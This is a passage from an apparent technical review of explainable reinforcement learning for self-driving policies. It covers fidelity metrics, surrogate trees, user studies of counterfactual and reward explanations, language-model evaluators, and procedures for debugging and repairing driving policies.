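Someone still has to decide which states matter. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) defines a critical state as one in which acting at random would be much worse than acting optimally. One can estimate this difference from the gap between a state's highest and average Q-values. The paper also tries identifying critical states by whether the policy strongly prefers a few actions, but finds Q-values more reliable.

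*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents CAPS, a method that groups similar states and draws the policy as a graph. For policies that produce probabilities, CAPS marks as critical the 10% of groups in which the policy is most certain. But a policy can be just as certain about holding its speed on an empty road. CAPS also builds its graph from at most 500 time steps, which would include only about ten near-collisions at the rate in the table.

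Both measures come from the policy itself, so they can miss a danger that the policy has not learned to recognise. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids this by replacing the policy's actions for several steps and measuring the loss in reward. This measure still depends on the reward, and HighwayEnv's penalty for a collision is small. For driving, a physical threshold such as a time to collision under two seconds would be more independent.

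A readable surrogate may be unable to match the policy. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision tree for a Mario game that failed to reproduce its policy's performance. Deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to follow. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that deeper trees were not always better on MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. It also found that a tree's agreement with the policy's actions predicted its performance better than the numerical error in its outputs did.

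A surrogate can also perform too well to be a faithful copy of the policy. In the SILVER paper, the decision tree for Ms Pacman outperformed the PPO policy it was supposed to explain, so it must have behaved differently from that policy.

*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) builds decision trees from a PPO policy that steers a simulated car among pedestrians using 64 laser beams. It compares two trees by marking the five most important beams in sample scenes, and rates the tree that concentrates on obstacles ahead as better. A good driver would attend to those obstacles, but the policy may rely on other beams, in which case the tree that looks less sensible would describe the policy more accurately.

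### Letting the surrogate drive

A surrogate's agreement with the policy on recorded states does not measure how the surrogate behaves after the two first disagree. If it matches the policy 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it matches on 40 decisions in a row is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. After one different action, the surrogate may reach states that are not in the recording.

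A closed-loop test puts the surrogate in control. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) runs a tree from the starting state until it reaches the end of a branch, then lets the original policy finish the episode. The change in performance shows how much worse the tree's choices are than the policy's. But a shallower tree returns control sooner, so it has less time to reduce performance. The paper suggests this is probably why some shallower trees did better.

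Earning a similar reward is also weaker evidence than choosing similar actions. The student networks that Samadi and colleagues trained in HighwayEnv earned about as much reward as their teachers, but two policies could earn similar rewards even if one overtakes and the other keeps right. A stricter test is whether both models respond similarly to interventions. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) randomly disturbs a policy's actions, records the effect on total reward, and trains a simplified model to respond similarly to the disturbances.

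Closed-loop tests can also check explanations that involve no surrogate. Irfan and colleagues ran such a test by handing control from the failing policy to the trained one at the explained decision. When the trained policy drove on its own, it reached the explained state in only 38 of 140 cases, so most of the explanations concern choices it would make in situations it had avoided.

### Predicting what the policy will do next

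A true explanation should help someone predict the policy's actions in new situations. Simulation accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct. The predictor can be a person or, as in the work by Kim and colleagues, a language model.

Their method, FAX, checks an explanation before anyone sees it. A language model first drafts an explanation with the help of several explanation tools. FAX then takes these steps:

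1. It splits the draft into separate claims, such as "it moved left because the car ahead was slow".
2. It marks the claims that rest on unreliable tools or on the language model's general knowledge.
3. For each marked claim, it plans up to three tests whose outcome the claim predicts. Here, it might raise the speed of the car ahead and expect the policy to stop choosing LEFT.
4. It runs the policy on the edited states and labels each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
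5. It rewrites the explanation, removing or correcting the refuted claims.

A claim that fails the test can still be true, because changing one car at a time can miss a cause, as in the AXIS example with two slow cars.

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on Crafter, a survival game, with three policies trained on different rewards. For each explanation, an evaluating model wrote five predictions, each stating an edit to the game state and the action the policy should then take. The researchers ran the policy to check these predictions. FAX scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative and 0.17 for the same system without the checking stage. When the language model reflected on its draft without testing it, the score was 0.18. The unchecked explanations were rated 0.99 for fluency despite their low score, so fluency was not a sign of accuracy.

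The comparison somewhat favours FAX, because FAX checks its claims by editing the state, which is also how the evaluator scores them. The other systems also did not get the same number of extra queries to the policy. Because the predictions come from the explanation itself, a vague explanation can get easy tests. "It brakes when it is about to crash" might score better than a detailed account of when the policy overtakes. A fixed set of test states would prevent this.

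An explanation can also score well by drawing on general knowledge instead of information about the model it is meant to explain. Kim and colleagues tested a language model that had no access to the explained models. It scored 0.74 on three standard data sets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would give 0.5. They then removed the most important input and retrained the explained models. On the reoffending data, the language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.54, because it was still describing what a typical model would do.

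The same thing could easily happen in driving, where anyone can guess that a car will brake for an obstacle. Studies should therefore measure how much an explanation improves on predictions made without it. If a person predicts 80 per cent of a policy's actions unaided and 82 per cent with an explanation, the explanation has added only two percentage points.

### Masking, noise and stability

XRL-Bench compares methods that rank a policy's inputs by importance. It covers six games, including Lunar Lander, Pong and a commercial basketball game. Four of its measures concern fidelity. Two replace inputs with zeros and count how often the policy's action stays the same. The other two add a little random noise and measure how far the output moves:

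average of |f(x) − f(x′)|

where f is the policy's output, x is the original state and x′ is the noisy one. Disturbing the important inputs should have a large effect, and disturbing the unimportant ones a small effect.

The measures do not always agree. These are the results for three of the seven methods on Cart Pole, the pole-balancing task:

| Method | Same action, important inputs masked (lower is better) | Same action, unimportant inputs masked (higher is better) | Effect of noise, important inputs (higher is better) | Effect of noise, unimportant inputs (lower is better) |
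|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed, scores best of the seven methods on masking. But adding noise to the inputs it ranks as unimportant changed the policy's output more than adding noise to the important ones. TabularLIME has the opposite pattern. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the imprecision of noise tests. Another possible cause is that TabularSHAP explains a set of decision trees trained to copy the policy, so any difference between the copy and the policy carries over into the explanation. Scores in general are slightly inflated because the benchmark uses two definitions of "important" and reports the better result.

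Masking would need adapting for HighwayEnv, because setting only the position of the car ahead to zero would put that car on top of the ego vehicle. Setting the car's whole row to zero removes it.

The fifth measure, relative input stability, checks whether similar states get similar explanations. It is the largest value, over slightly altered states, of

(relative change in the explanation) / (relative change in the state)

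If the gap to the car ahead grows from 20 to 20.2 m (1 per cent) and its importance rises from 0.50 to 0.60 (20 per cent), the ratio of the change in importance to the change in the gap is 20. Lower values mean more stable explanations. On Cart Pole, the seven methods ranged from 13.7 to 54.7.

Stability alone is poor evidence of fidelity. A method that gave the same explanation for every state would be perfectly stable. A true explanation should also change abruptly where the policy switches from braking to overtaking, so a fairer test would compare only nearby states in which the policy chooses the same action.

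### When the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts need not come from measurement error. They construct a model with four inputs and a score of 20 when all four are on. Turning off one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the inputs, and three established criteria evaluate them:

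| Importance of the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the importance an explanation assigns to an input and the drop in score when only that input is turned off. Sufficiency is the score lost when only the two highest-ranked inputs stay on, and comprehensiveness is the score lost when only those two are turned off. All the numbers are exact, and a different explanation does best on each criterion.

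The last row scores well on comprehensiveness because its top two inputs, the third and fourth, can substitute for each other. Turning off either one alone causes a drop of only 2 or 1, but turning off both causes a drop of 19.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a fidelity requirement is incomplete until one decides what the explanation claims, which altered inputs bear on the claim, and how to combine the results. They reconstruct eight published criteria as different answers to these questions. The right answers depend on the explanation's purpose, which they illustrate with the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. When two factors hurt an application only in combination, one bank's method divides the blame between them. This can leave both off a short list of reasons, even if correcting either one would help the applicant more than correcting anything on the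 list.

Their analysis covers importance scores and selected inputs, and they think that something similar may hold for counterfactual explanations. For the image with the added car, different readings of the caption would call for different tests:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The policy brakes on this edited image | One query |
| The added car is what makes it brake | Separate edits to the car and the markings |
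| It brakes whenever the left lane is blocked | Many scenes, with cars at different distances and speeds |
| Braking here would change how the drive ends | A closed-loop run |

Published tests on driving systems mostly address the second claim. Researchers have changed claimed causes in camera-based planners, in models that write their own reasons, and in the training log of a small table-based policy. Samadi and colleagues tested surrogates of HighwayEnv policies by comparing rewards and checking whether edits carried over to the teacher. The agreement scores in SILVER and *ReShap* come from games, as do all of XRL-Bench's results. Kim and colleagues measured simulation accuracy on a game and three data sets. These tests would be easy to try on driving in HighwayEnv, since its observation table is small and simple to edit.

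## Do explanations help people understand a driving policy?

An explanation can be true of a policy and still be useless to its reader. Testing whether it helps requires a study with people, and such studies are uncommon. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

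### Tasks and ratings

Some studies give people a task with a right answer, such as predicting what the policy will do. Others ask people how satisfied, confident or trusting they feel. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings reveal people's opinion of an explanation but not whether it works. They want researchers to measure whether explanations change what people do, and they suggest several tasks:

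| Task | Example for the lane change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will the car move left or brake? | Often easy to guess |
| Identify the goal | Did training mainly reward speed or keeping right? | Needs several policies trained on different rewards |
| Identify the sub-goal | Is the car overtaking or heading for an exit? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
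| Find a change that alters the action | Which car would have to move for this one to brake? | A counterfactual explanation may contain the answer |

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a baseline group that gets no explanation. They want people's confidence to match their performance. Someone who wrongly believes they understand a policy may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation.

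### COViz: working out what a policy was rewarded for

Amitai and colleagues ran two studies of COViz, the method that shows a video of what would have followed the policy's second-best action. They trained three HighwayEnv policies on different rewards:

| Policy | Changing lanes | High speed | Rightmost lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Participants watched four scenes for each policy and then answered questions such as whether the car cared more about high speed or changing lanes. The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, and each of them saw only one type of explanation:

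| What participants saw | Participants | Correct answers | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving clips only | 27 | 31% | 5.40 |
| Clips with counterfactual rollouts | 30 | 42% | 4.90 |
| Clips with reward bars | 31 | 45% | 5.06 |
| Clips with both | 27 | 64% | 5.29 |

The group that saw both rollouts and bars did significantly better than each of the other groups. The difference between the rollouts-only and bars-only groups was not significant, and the main text includes no test of whether either group did better than the group that saw plain clips. The group with the fewest correct answers gave the highest satisfaction ratings, but the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

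It is unclear what score people would have got by guessing, because the answer options are in a supplement, not in the paper itself. Amitai and colleagues call the scores for rollouts and bars better than random, but each question compares two parts of the reward, and elsewhere they compare results with a coin toss, which suggests two options. Guessing would then give 50 per cent, and three of the four groups scored lower than that. With a third option, such as "equally", guessing would give 33 per cent. The 31 per cent for plain clips fits three options better, since with two the clips would have had to mislead people. Either way, the combination beat guessing, but rollouts alone may not have.

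The combined display may also have had an unfair advantage. The paper's description suggests that the bars-only display covered only the chosen action, while the combined display also had bars for the foil. If so, some of the improvement could have come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from the video.

Another problem is that the study marked answers against the reward weights, which may not be obvious from a policy's behaviour. Suppose policy 1 collects each reward at every step where it applies, and a lane change takes one step. Excluding the speed reward, moving left and back again earns 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 over two steps, while staying in the rightmost lane earns 16. The best plan on an empty road is therefore to drive fast on the right and never change lanes. A viewer would reasonably conclude that speed matters more to this policy than changing lanes, but the study would mark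 that answer wrong. The combination helped most with policy 1, perhaps because the bars showed information that the driving did not.

In the second study, 49 people saw all three types of explanation, each with a different policy. They answered 63 per cent of questions correctly with the combination, 48 per cent with bars and 40 per cent with rollouts. They always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised its score, but the first study did not have this problem and gave similar results.

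Participants' preferences were the reverse of these results. Of the 49 participants, 28 ranked the rollouts first, although the rollouts had led to the fewest correct answers, and 26 (53 per cent) ranked the combination last. One called the combination "too confusing". Average confidence was slightly lower with the combination than with either part alone, but the difference was not significant. A developer who chose between these displays by asking users which they preferred would probably have picked the least effective one.

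### CEMA: ratings of quality and trust

The studies of CEMA relied on ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain, in their own words, what a self-driving car was doing in animations of four scenarios. The researchers discarded 26 of the 408 explanations as empty, and other participants then rated the rest.

In a second survey, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scenario, they saw ten drawn at random from a pool of five CEMA explanations and the 25 best-rated human ones. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.31 and the human ones about 3.15, but the difference was not significant. When the survey did not highlight which explanations came from CEMA, the difference grew to 0.22 and became significant.

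CEMA's sentences therefore read at least as well as good explanations by ordinary people. But both the people who wrote the human explanations and the raters had only watched the animations. They couldn't check what had made the planner act, so the ratings measure how persuasive the explanations are, not how accurately they describe the planner's reasons.

To measure trust, Gyevnar and colleagues gave half the participants a questionnaire about autonomous vehicles before they read any explanations and the other half the same questionnaire afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who answered afterwards, from an estimated baseline of 1.53. The difference was significant, but the researchers still describe trust as low.

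This increase is hard to attribute to CEMA, because on average it generated fewer than two of the ten explanations each participant read per scenario. People who rated CEMA's explanations more highly also reported more trust, which Gyevnar and colleagues take as a sign that its explanations may be better at building trust. It is equally possible that people who already trust self-driving cars rate explanations of the cars' behavior more highly.

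### When higher trust is a mistake

Several participants in the CEMA study said they would have preferred more cautious driving. In one scenario, the car pulls out at a junction without stopping because it predicts that another vehicle will wait. A clear explanation of that decision might give a passenger good reason to trust the car less.

More trust is an improvement only if the policy deserves it. Suppose people rate their trust in two policies on a five-point scale, with these invented results:

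| Explanation | Careful policy | Policy that tailgates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Only explanation B helps people tell the two policies apart, but a study that measured only average trust would favor explanation A and find that B had no effect. A useful test needs at least one policy that drives badly. The CEMA study used a single planner, so it could not have detected the difference between A and B.

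The GANterfactual-RL study by Huber and colleagues came closer to such a test, though with Ms Pacman instead of driving. Three policies had learned from different rewards: one for the game's normal score, which favours eating ghosts, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants saw five scenes for each policy with the action it chose. Two of the three groups could also move a slider that turned each scene into a counterfactual state. They then picked the objects that mattered most to each policy, for a maximum score of 3:

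| Group | Participants | Average score | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterfactuals | 30 | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Method by Olson and colleagues | 28 | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 | Not significantly higher than either group |

GANterfactual-RL did significantly better than both alternatives. Its lead over the group without counterfactuals may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, and this rule could not apply to that group. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven of its 30 people and the group without counterfactuals lost none of its 30, so the exclusions may have removed careless participants from only one of these groups.

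Next, participants chose which policy should play for them if they wanted a high score, and which if they wanted to survive. The counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that understanding a strategy is not enough to predict its results. The policy that avoids ghosts survived for an average of 6,490 steps but scored only 944 points, while the one that eats them scored 2,036 points in 708 steps. Someone who understood both strategies could easily assume that the longer game would bring more points. Likewise, a person may correctly identify that a driving policy favours speed without knowing how often it crashes.

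*RACCER* found the same split between understanding a policy and choosing one. In the dragon-hunting grid world, 63 people saw counterfactual states from RACCER and 58 saw ones from GANterfactual-RL. Both groups studied ten scenes for each of two policies, then predicted the action in ten new scenes without explanations. The RACCER group got 76.2 per cent right and the other group 70.9 per cent, a significant difference of about one correct answer in 20.

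Participants then had to say which policy would keep costs low and which would finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.2 per cent of the time and the other group 58.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference between the groups was not significant, but the RACCER group rated their explanations as more useful, more detailed and more complete.

The study had no group without explanations, so participants might have predicted the actions just as well from the ten scenes alone. Participants also saw only realistic counterfactual states. This was sensible for a fair test of understanding, but it excluded the impossible scenes that GANterfactual-RL sometimes produces, so the two methods may have looked more alike than they are in practice.

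### Is a contrast easier to follow?

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether contrastive explanations make a whole policy easier to understand.

Participants first memorised the simple policy that a player called Alice used to move through a maze. She went up in the lower half, went down in the upper half, and stayed put if blocked. Participants then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the two players differed, and otherwise read "same as Alice". A contrastive explanation of a driving policy might describe it as the same as a cautious driver's, except that it overtakes when the left lane is free.

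The small trees had four or five end points and the large ones nine or ten. Each participant used both kinds of tree in all four combinations of size:

| Size of the two trees | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | Neither | Complete |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | Complete | Complete |
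| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | Neither | Neither |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | Complete | Neither |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The contrastive tree was not significantly better on any measure, even when it was about half the size of the complete tree. Narayanan and colleagues think that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have offset the benefit of a shorter tree, and that a contrastive tree might help more if the complete tree were too large to follow.

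The result applies to people who cope well with decision trees, since the analysis excluded the 36 of 87 recruits who failed the practice questions. It is also weak evidence about questions like "why LEFT rather than SLOWER?", because a person who asks that already has braking in mind, whereas these participants had to learn the foil from scratch. The policies were randomly generated rules, so they had no purpose for a contrast to reveal. For driving, the study suggests that explanations should not require people to remember a reference policy.

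### Identifying a goal in Ms Pacman

The most direct comparison of explanation methods also comes from outside driving. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms Pacman policies with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people a game scene with an explanation and asked which of the four goals the policy was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four methods, and guessing would give 25 per cent:

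| Method | What it shows | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | Video of the policy playing on from a similar scene in training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Reward summary | Rewards the policy expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Action description | A sentence that gives the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
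| SARFA | A saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the video worked for all four goals. The reward summary scored 50.5 per cent for the policy that tried to lose a life, which people could recognise from the minus sign because no other policy had negative rewards. It averaged about 30 per cent on the other three goals. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

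People's own judgement did not reflect these differences well. They rated their understanding almost as highly for the one-sentence description as for the video, although their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and self-rated understanding or ease. With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers and got 24 per cent of those right. Accuracy generally rose with confidence only for the video.

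The sentence and the saliency map explain only the next action, so unsurprisingly they reveal little about a long-term goal. They might do better on another task, such as predicting that action from the map. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a plain description of the next action can stand in for having no explanation, so the sentence also serves as a kind of control. Compared with the sentence, the video added 24 percentage points.

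Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening comprehension questions. Both could have lowered the scores. Even so, these results make COViz's 57 per cent of first-place votes and the ratings in the CEMA study seem less reassuring, since people can feel they understand an explanation without being able to use it.

### A language model as the evaluator

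Studies with people are slow and expensive, and Gyevnár and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model when they tested AXIS. Claude 3.5 read each explanation of a driving scenario and did three things. It rated how satisfying, complete, detailed and trustworthy the explanation seemed, compared it with an expert's explanation, and chose the vehicle's goal and next action from four options each. The table gives its accuracy on the last task, with explanations that five other models wrote with and without access to the simulator:

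| Model that wrote the explanation | Goal, no simulator | Goal, AXIS | Action, no simulator | Action, AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

Given a description of the scene but no explanation, the evaluator identified 56 per cent of goals and 53 per cent of actions, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Explanations written without the simulator lowered its accuracy on goals for four of the five models. AXIS raised that accuracy above the no-explanation level for four of the five, but helped much less with actions. The percentages are consistent with a test of 22 questions per model, so GPT-4.1's improvement from 59 to 73 per cent would be three more correct answers.

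AXIS also raised the scores for agreement with the expert by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. But its published scores come from whichever round's draft the evaluator itself rated best for preference and correctness, while the versions without the simulator had only one attempt. Picking the best of about five attempts would raise the average score even if the simulator contributed nothing.

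AXIS lowered the preference ratings for three of the five models. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the evaluator often gave explanations lower ratings for leaving out exact times and distances, details that people may not want. They acknowledge this bias and plan a comparison with human participants.

A language model can reasonably replace people in early screening of explanations. If an explanation doesn't improve the model's predictions of a car's next move, the text may lack the necessary information. Researchers can check thousands of explanations this way before they recruit anyone. A model is much less suitable for measuring trust or confusion. The participants who found bars and videos together too much to take in were reacting to mental effort, and testing with a model that easily processes a long list of coordinates is unlikely to reveal that problem. Researchers could test how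 far a model can replace people by giving both the same driving questions and explanations, then checking whether they rank the explanations in the same order.

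## Using explanations to find and repair faults

An engineer who sees a policy make a mistake wants an explanation that leads to a repair. Repairing ordinary software means finding the faulty code, working out how it causes the failure, and changing it. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found only 15 papers from 2015 to early 2025 that do any of this for self-driving systems. Their review covers systems built from separate modules, where an engineer can inspect each stage. A single trained network has no faulty line of code to find. The cause of a mistake may lie in its inputs, reward or training experience, and counterfactual explanations can help to tell these apart.

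### Debugging a bad lane change

Suppose the ego vehicle is again driving at 25 m/s, 20 m behind a car doing 20 m/s. This time, a van in the left lane is 12 m ahead and doing 18 m/s, so the gap closes in under two seconds. The policy chooses LEFT and hits the van. The following procedure combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately:

1. Pick the failure and repeat it. Restore the saved state and run the policy many times with different random draws. If it crashes in 60 of 200 runs, a repair has to lower that number.
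2. Choose the foil. SLOWER is more useful than IDLE, which would also end in a crash. Force SLOWER to confirm that braking avoids the van. If it doesn't, the mistake came earlier, and a search over past actions like ACTER's can look for it.
3. Find the smallest change to the scene that makes the policy brake.
4. Form a hypothesis about why that change matters.
5. Test the hypothesis on fresh scenes.
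6. Repair the cause, which usually means training again.
7. Check that the new policy handles closing gaps and has not become worse at anything else.

In step 3, suppose the policy still moves left when the engineer lowers the van's speed to 10 m/s, but brakes when the van is only 8 m ahead. The policy then seems to respond to the van's distance but not its speed.

The smallest change that prevents a crash can differ from the smallest set of causes that reproduces it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a neural network steers a car into obstacle 6 on a track. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does. Engineers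 can find more examples of the failure by keeping a sufficient set and varying everything else, but to avoid the failure they need to know what to remove.

On tracks with 15 to 19 obstacles, the search for a set of obstacles to remove took between 52 and 2,305 simulations, always fewer than trying every combination in order of size would have taken. The HighJax table holds only four other vehicles, so an engineer could try all 16 combinations. One weakness of the definition is that any change in the type of failure counts, so a removal qualifies even if the car then hits a different obstacle.

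### Telling four causes apart

The same crash could have at least four causes, and each calls for a different repair:

| Hypothesis | What would support it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cue | The choice changes with the van's distance but not its speed | Train on scenes where distance and danger don't go together |
| Missing input | The van is in the simulator but not in the observation | Add the van to the observation |
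| Badly set reward | The policy estimates the crash risk correctly and still prefers LEFT | Raise the collision penalty |
| Thin training data | The policy underestimates the risk, and its training log has few closing gaps | Train on more of them |

Editing the scene can show that the policy relies on a wrong cue, provided the engineer changes distance and speed separately. It can miss an absent input if the engineer edits only the existing rows of the observation. In dense traffic, the van could be the fifth-closest vehicle and drop out of the HighJax table, and a fast car coming up from behind would never appear in it. Comparing the observation with the simulator's full state shows which vehicles are missing. If the policy brakes once the engineer writes the van into the table by hand, the network can use the information but wasn't receiving it.

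Comparing the policy's risk estimate with rollout outcomes can distinguish a bad reward from poor training. If LEFT leads to an immediate crash in 60 of 200 runs, the collision part of its Q-value should be about −0.3. If it is, and LEFT still has the highest total Q-value, the fault is in the reward, as in the earlier reward decomposition. If the collision part is only −0.02, training has left the policy underestimating the risk. Like that decomposition, this comparison needs a separate output for collisions.

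The engineer can then use the training log to find out why the estimate is wrong. Irfan and colleagues trace a preference to particular bad experiences, but searching logged events this way cannot identify experiences missing from the log. To check whether the policy had too little data, the engineer has to count how often closing gaps occurred during training.

These causes can also overlap. If nearly every vehicle in the training traffic drove at about the same speed, distance alone would have predicted most collisions, and training would have done little to make the network use speed. The network would then rely on the wrong cue because the training data covered too narrow a range of speeds.

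### Fresh scenes and side effects

A hypothesis based on one crash may be true only of that crash. Suppose the engineer's hypothesis is that the policy ignores the van's speed. The engineer could test it on 100 new scenes in which the gap is closing and 100 with the same distances in which the gap is opening. If the hypothesis is right, the policy will move left about equally often in both sets.

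The repaired policy should be tested on another set of scenes. Shaw and colleagues warn that automated repairs can fit the test suite too closely and cause new faults elsewhere. The easiest way for a policy to pass every lane-change test with a closing gap is never to overtake, so the final check should include open gaps, where the policy should choose LEFT, as well as junctions and ordinary traffic. It should also compare the repaired policy with one retrained without the repair, because separate training runs differ even when nothing has been repaired.

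### Can people find faults this way?

The best evidence that explanations can reveal faults comes from a video game. Olson and colleagues trained two agents to play Space Invaders, one of which could not see its own ship. The two scored almost equally well. The researchers also tried other flaws, such as hiding half the screen, but these changed the play so obviously that nobody would have needed an explanation to notice them.

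The 60 participants, none of them experts in machine learning, first watched each agent play a full game. They said which one they thought was faulty and which of four objects it could not see. They then studied ten explanations for each agent, marked the objects it seemed to respond to, saw a summary of their own marks, and answered again. Half of them saw generated counterfactual states. The others saw the most similar real frame in which the agent had acted differently:

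| Explanation | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual state | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Similar real frame | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the flaw beforehand. Guessing would get both answers right 12.5 per cent of the time. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, which confused people. The number who couldn't tell which agent was faulty rose from two to seven. The claim in the paper's text that the real frames significantly improved identification contradicts these figures.

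The task was easier than most debugging. Participants knew that one agent had a sensor fault and chose from four possible objects. As Huber and colleagues point out, they only had to notice that one object never changed. The researchers also used a stronger generator setting for the faulty agent to make its edits more visible, which may have helped people tell the agents apart. The result suggests that counterfactual states could expose a driving policy that receives no information about the left lane. It provides little evidence about whether they could reveal a bad reward or too little training data.

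A study with driving was less encouraging. Gajcin and Dusparic showed 60 people crashes from HighwayEnv. One group saw ACTER's alternative actions. The other saw which past action to change, but not what to replace it with. After ten examples, everyone judged nine new crashes without explanations:

| Explanation in the examples | Found the action to change | Corrected the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Which action to change, and its replacement | 42.6% | 17.0% |
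| Which action to change | 42.2% | 18.5% |

These percentages are consistent with 115 versus 114 correct answers out of 270, and 46 versus 50. Neither difference was significant. The group that saw the replacements still rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and reported more confidence. Gajcin and Dusparic find this worrying because people may rely on a policy they don't understand.

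The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind helped. Participants also had to apply lessons from ten crashes to new ones, whereas an engineer investigating a crash would have an explanation of that crash. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that experts might benefit more and plan to test this.

Neither study asked anyone to repair a policy. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also set a fault-finding task on a simulated highway, but compared a tool for querying the agent's behaviour with video summaries. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes a more direct test, in which a developer uses an explanation method to try to repair a deliberately broken agent and is scored on how well the repaired agent performs. The scoring is objective because the developer does not have to name the cause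 of the fault. However, a developer could also raise the score by training the agent for longer, so the test needs a comparison group that gets no explanation.

### CRAFT: learning from paths not taken

Some recent methods train the policy on counterfactual outcomes without involving an engineer. *RefineDrive* (2026) still explains failures in part. When a driving model fails in simulation, the method uses the simulator's records to identify the cause, such as the side on which the car left the road. It then looks for a small correction to the planned path and trains the model on both the cause and the correction. If it finds no safe path, it doesn't correct that failure. CRAFT and CounterPlay repair policies without explaining them.

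CRAFT, by Chen and colleagues, starts with a model that proposes many candidate trajectories and gives each a probability. The model drives in CARLA, and training repeats these steps:

1. At each state the car visits, record all the candidates and carry out one.
2. Simulate every candidate for two seconds in a simplified copy of the scene, and score its progress, safety and compliance with traffic rules.
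3. Compare each score R with the others from the same state.
4. Make candidates with above-average scores more probable.
5. Adjust the probability of the trajectory that the car carried out if it led to a collision or another violation in CARLA.
6. Limit how far the model moves from a slowly updated copy of itself.

The comparison in step 3 is

A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at that state. If LEFT scores 20, SLOWER 60 and IDLE 10, then A is −0.46, 1.39 and −0.93, and training shifts probability towards SLOWER. The policy thus learns from braking even though the car never braked.

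However, the simplified scene can mislead it. A candidate can earn up to 8 for progress at each of 20 steps, for a discounted total of up to about 133, while a collision subtracts 40 to 60. The published formula does not stop the progress reward after a collision. Unless the code does, a candidate that drives through another car could score higher than one that brakes to a stop. Step 5 can partly correct such errors because it uses what happened in CARLA.

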